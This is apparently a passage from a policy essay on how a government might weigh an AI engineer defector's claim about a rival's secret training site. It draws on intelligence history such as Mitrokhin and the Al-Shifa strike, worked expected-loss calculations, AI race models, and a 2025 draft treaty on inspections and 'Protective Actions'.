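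Ericson (2025), in *The Spy in the Archive*, a review for the CIA's journal, calls the CIA's decision to turn Mitrokhin away "almost inexplicable", because the agency was then hunting for the traitor who turned out to be Aldrich Ames. Mitrokhin's notes couldn't have identified Ames, since they stopped in 1984 and Ames began spying in 1985, but the CIA didn't know that at the time. Britain shared the material, so the mistake delayed American access to the archive but didn't prevent it. The FBI called the archive the most detailed counterintelligence material it had ever received.

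Protecting Mitrokhin also delayed action on his revelations. His notes identified Melita Norwood, a British woman who had spied for the Soviet Union for decades. Britain's Security Service felt unable to interview her in 1992, partly because that might have endangered him. It reviewed her case in 1993, decided against involving the police, and then let the case slip "out of sight". By 1999 the attorney general believed that a court would reject a prosecution because the authorities had known about her for so long. A service that restricts a report to protect its source therefore needs to set a date to review the restriction.

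### The sources lost in China

China killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA sources over two years beginning in 2010, according to a New York Times report carried in The Irish Times' *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants*. DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017) puts the number at up to 20 and notes that the report relied on ten unnamed current and former officials.

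Investigators disagreed about the cause. Some suspected a traitor inside the CIA, and others thought China had broken into the system the agency used to communicate with its sources. Goldman's *Ex-CIA Officer Suspected of Compromising Chinese Informants is Arrested* reports that suspicion fell on a former officer, Jerry Chun Shing Lee, while some former officials blamed a combination of betrayal, hacking and careless work.

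A source who stays in place can disappear while a service is still checking their story. But if hacking or careless contact exposed these people, more frequent messages and hurried meetings would have put them in greater danger. An AI engineer who keeps working at the institute might be safer if the service asked three well-chosen questions and then made no contact for months. The losses also can't be converted into a rate for the calculation below, because nobody outside the CIA knows how many sources it had.

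### The strike on Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. American officials believed that the plant, with financial support from Osama bin Laden, was making EMPTA, a chemical used to produce VX nerve gas. Their main evidence was a soil sample from near the plant that had tested positive for EMPTA.

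Part of the case came from a man who had managed money for bin Laden. He defected to Saudi Arabia in early 1998 and said that bin Laden had invested in the plant. Clarke and McCarthy (2000), in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, set out this and the other evidence for President Bill Clinton. They also explained that analysts had linked the plant to Sudan's military industries partly because of the soil sample, then linked it to bin Laden partly through those industries. Several of the links therefore depended on the same soil sample.

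The 9/11 Commission also found signs of circular reporting. Senior State Department officials and the White House staff were probably relying on one report, though the State Department officials thought they had received separate confirmation. Before the strike, Mary McCarthy, who was responsible for intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, had warned that the government needed "much better intelligence on this facility" before considering any options. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, worried that they might spare the plant and someone would then release nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. He wrote later that year that holding back would have been "the height of irresponsibility" (The Washington Times, 2005).

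The missiles killed one employee and wounded eleven, according to the encyclopaedia article *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*. They also destroyed the largest medicine factory in Khartoum. An American official had said there was no evidence that the plant sold commercial products. The Independent reported that it made medicines and belonged to a businessman who had bought it earlier that year. Clarke and McCarthy confirm that officials hadn't known about the change of owner. Washington then rejected Sudan's call for a UN investigation and refused to let an independent laboratory test the soil, according to Human Rights Watch. Rouhi (1999) notes in *Analytical credibility* how little the US government disclosed about the sample.

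None of this proves that the plant had no link to chemical weapons. Clinton and his advisers continued to defend the strike. Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, later testified that the group had worked on chemical weapons in Khartoum, which The New York Review of Books considered partial but striking support for the American claim. But he described a different site. The 9/11 Commission found no independent evidence about Al-Shifa itself, and the strike had destroyed the plant, where inspectors might have found some.

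The commission thought that the quality of the evidence, the strikes' failure to kill bin Laden and the political fight at home probably all affected later decisions about using force against him. Berger said he hadn't felt constrained. If the commission is right, acting on a weak case made it harder to use force later.

### A calculation with ignoring, acting and waiting

Berger compared striking the plant with leaving it alone. Adding a third option, waiting for more evidence, often changes which choice is best. The next example applies this to the engineer's claim, using invented losses in arbitrary units.

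| What the government does | Loss if the claim is true | Loss if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 100 | 0 |
| Responds fully at once | 0 | 40 |
| Waits, and the checks settle the matter | 20 | 0 |
| Waits, loses the source, then ignores the claim | 100 | 0 |
| Waits, loses the source, then responds | 20 | 40 |

The example assumes that a prompt response prevents all the harm, that checking costs nothing, and that the checks always give the right answer unless the service loses the source first. The service has a 30 per cent chance of losing the source whether or not the claim is true, so losing the source is not evidence for or against it. If the source is lost, the government chooses whichever response has the lower expected loss.

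At the 24 per cent probability worked out earlier for the engineer's site, the expected loss is 0.24 × 100 = 24 from ignoring the claim and 0.76 × 40 = 30.4 from responding at once. If the government waits and loses the source, ignoring the claim is still the better choice, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.24 × (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100), or about 10.6.

At 70 per cent, the expected loss from responding at once is only 0.3 × 40 = 12. A government that waited and lost the source would now respond anyway, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (0.3 × 40) = 17.6. With these losses, responding at once is better than waiting above about 58 per cent.

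That threshold depends heavily on the cost of delay.

| Loss from delay if the claim is true | Respond at once above this probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 85% |
| 20 | 58% |
| 40 | 41% |
| 60 | 36% |

High stakes alone don't make waiting a mistake. Suppose the loss from ignoring a true claim were 1,000 instead of 100, with the other losses unchanged. If the claim had a 24 per cent chance of being true, ignoring it would now be reckless, but the expected loss would still be lower from waiting (about 14) than from responding at once (30.4). Waiting becomes worse than responding at once only if delay also does more harm. If the loss from delay were 200, the expected loss from waiting would be about 57. Berger's subway argument was a good reason to take the report seriously, but to justify striking that week he also needed a reason to think the gas might be used before the CIA could learn more.

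Protecting the source reduces the expected harm from waiting. If resettling the engineer cut the chance of losing them from 30 to 10 per cent, the expected harm from waiting at 24 per cent would fall from 10.6 to 6.7. That is a good reason to protect the engineer even though their story is probably false.

In practice, checking takes resources, and embassies see many walk-ins. If each investigation counted as a loss of one unit, it would be best to ignore any claim with less than about a 2 per cent chance of being true.

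### What a government can do while it waits

Most of the useful responses fall well short of sanctions or missiles.

| Response | What it gains | Cost if the claim is false | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettle the engineer | The engineer stays safe and available for questions | Housing and guards | A planted engineer learns what the service wants to know |
| Copy perishable evidence | Code, messages, logs and fresh memories | Specialists' time | Careless copying makes forgery harder to detect |
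| Redirect satellites, interception and other sources | Evidence that doesn't depend on the engineer | Less attention for other targets | Unusual activity warns the ministry |
| Ask the other government privately | An explanation, or an odd refusal to give one | Embarrassment | The ministry learns what has leaked |
| Request an inspection | Possible access to logs and staff | Less credibility for the next request | Operators delete records first |
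| Make reversible preparations | A faster response later | Money and effort | The rival notices and prepares too |

The first three responses don't require telling the other government anything, so they should normally come before the others. Copying evidence is more urgent for AI because a company may delete job logs on a schedule and a training secret may be worthless within months. Specialists should copy the engineer's laptop before anyone explores it, and the engineer should write down dates and names before hearing the interviewers' theories.

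Quiet diplomacy takes better judgement because it warns the accused government. When Britain and the United States privately raised Pasechnik's account in 1990, the Soviet Union denied it, and laboratory staff had months to prepare before the visits took place. A request for an inspection can also fail. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency asked for a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, which made other governments more suspicious, but the inspectors still couldn't see the material.

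Reversible preparations might include drafting export controls without issuing them, holding one suspicious chip shipment for a few weeks, or tightening security at domestic AI laboratories. Suppose such a measure halves the loss from delay but wastes 2 units if the claim is false. If the claim has a 24 per cent chance of being true, the measure barely reduces the loss from waiting, from 10.6 to 10.4. At 70 per cent, it reduces the loss from 17.6 to 11.2, which makes waiting slightly better than responding at once. Preparations are therefore most useful when the claim is probably true but the government still has serious doubts.

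A decision to wait also needs a deadline. CIA headquarters gave sound reasons each time it refused Tolkachev early on, but apparently set no date for reconsidering. The service could tell the minister that it will report again in six weeks, and list in advance the findings that would lead it to recommend a stronger response.

### Why AI may leave less time

The best argument for acting quickly is that a finished model is much harder to deal with than one in training. Once training ends, the ministry can copy the model to other sites, and disabling the original site would no longer remove the capability. On the generous assumptions used earlier, the engineer's site could complete a training run a hundred times larger than those of 2024 in about four months. An intelligence service that took as long with the engineer as the CIA did with Tolkachev could miss several such runs.

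Leads in AI can also be short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If so, a year of checking might outlast the lead a government was trying to protect.

But these arguments apply more to some claims than to others. If the engineer reports that the ministry has just approved a budget, a few months of checking should do little harm, because construction may take 18 to 30 months. If the engineer says that a training run will finish in three weeks, delay may do almost as much harm as ignoring the claim. If the run began in June 2026, it may already be over, and a strike on the building would come too late. The government would then do better to find out what the model can do and who has copies.

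### How a report could make a race more dangerous

The case for restraint is also stronger for AI than the example suggests, because acting on a false claim could do far more harm than wasting money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how information about rivals can affect safety.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's safety level; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A team that cuts safety is therefore more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

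The teams also vary in enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind if its rival succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. The capability range shows how much skill can matter compared with cutting safety.

| Two teams | Neither knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% risk of disaster | 33% | 42% |
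| Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, each increase in knowledge raises the risk. When a team discovers a close rival, a small cut in safety can decide the race, so both teams are tempted to make one. In the second row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, it is safer for both teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Ignorance is safest in both rows, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build trust and reach agreements.

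Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, show that the result depends on the earlier model's assumption that even a tiny advantage guarantees victory. When they allow luck to affect who wins, sharing information often reduces the risk, because teams that discover a large gap between them compete less. Sharing is more dangerous than not sharing only when small leads are very likely to decide the race.

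Neither model fits a defector's report exactly, because the teams in the models learn the truth, whereas the engineer gives one side a report that may be false. Even so, the models suggest that the most dangerous claim a defector can make is that a rival has almost caught up. A government that wrongly believes this may shorten safety testing to win a close race that doesn't exist. In a partial precedent that Emery and colleagues mention, uncertainty about Germany's progress was one reason the American atomic bomb project put speed ahead of safety.

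The false claim could also come true. If the government announces a crash programme because of the engineer's story, the rival may start one in reply, and later evidence of the rival's programme would seem to prove the engineer right. The 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project, which came with a request for billions of dollars, could have had this effect if officials had believed it without checking. In the worked example, raising the loss assigned to a mistaken full response from 40 to 100 would move the threshold for immediate action from 58 to 78 per cent.

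The arguments for speed and for restraint both have a real basis, because AI has features that make both delay and false alarms more harmful. Which risk matters more depends on the response. Moving a satellite is unlikely to start a race, so there is little reason to delay it. Cutting safety tests or announcing a crash programme could do lasting damage, and should require much stronger evidence.

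### Sabotage on the strength of a belief

Some strategists would have states maintain a standing threat to act against rivals' projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that states will disable any rival project that threatens to give its owner overwhelming power or to escape human control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that threats of sabotage could become the default, and that states might then avoid provocative projects without anyone carrying out an attack.

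The steps proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* begin with spying on a rival's AI project. Covert sabotage comes next, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often, followed by open cyberattacks on cooling or power. The last steps are physical attacks on data centres and then wider hostilities. The paper recommends that rivals make these steps clear to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

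The threat might discourage a secret programme, but it also makes a false report more dangerous. Under this regime, a state can expect an attack if any rival *believes* that its project is an unacceptable risk, and a planted engineer could create that belief. Supporters of covert sabotage value how often training runs fail for ordinary reasons, because this helps to hide an attack. But such failures also mean that a ministry whose run fails soon after an engineer defects may mistake a software fault for sabotage and retaliate.

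Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that governments can tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services without relying on espionage alone. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. Until such inspections exist, a government that has only a defecting engineer's word would have a poor basis for sabotage or any other step beyond spying.

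### What the 2025 draft agreement would do

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 sets out several steps between suspecting a violation and using force. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit large AI training runs. A member that suspected another of cheating would notify that state, which would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this did not resolve the concern, the coalition's Executive Council could order an inspection, and the accused state would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

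These deadlines are short by arms control standards, since the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but they may still be too long for AI. A state that received the complaint on a Monday could have until the following Sunday before inspectors entered. It would struggle to remove 54,000 chips in that time, but it could copy the model elsewhere over a network and alter the logs. A member with a strong case could save several days by requesting an inspection immediately.

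The larger difficulty is that the whole Executive Council must agree to an inspection, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run independent checks, but those checks often couldn't show what was happening inside the site the engineer described.

If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. A member could also take Protective Actions on its own authority if it had "credible evidence" that someone was developing or about to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Except in emergencies, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to explain its action publicly,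 limit it to the AI project and stop once the threat had ended. The council would review the action.

The article on Protective Actions doesn't specify how strong credible evidence must be, or whether one human source is enough. American officials considered their evidence about Al-Shifa credible, and a review after the strike could not have undone the factory's destruction. A stricter version could require at least one piece of evidence independent of the original source before any physical attack. That rule might lose valuable time if the engineer were telling the truth, but it would stop a single fabricator or planted source from starting a war.
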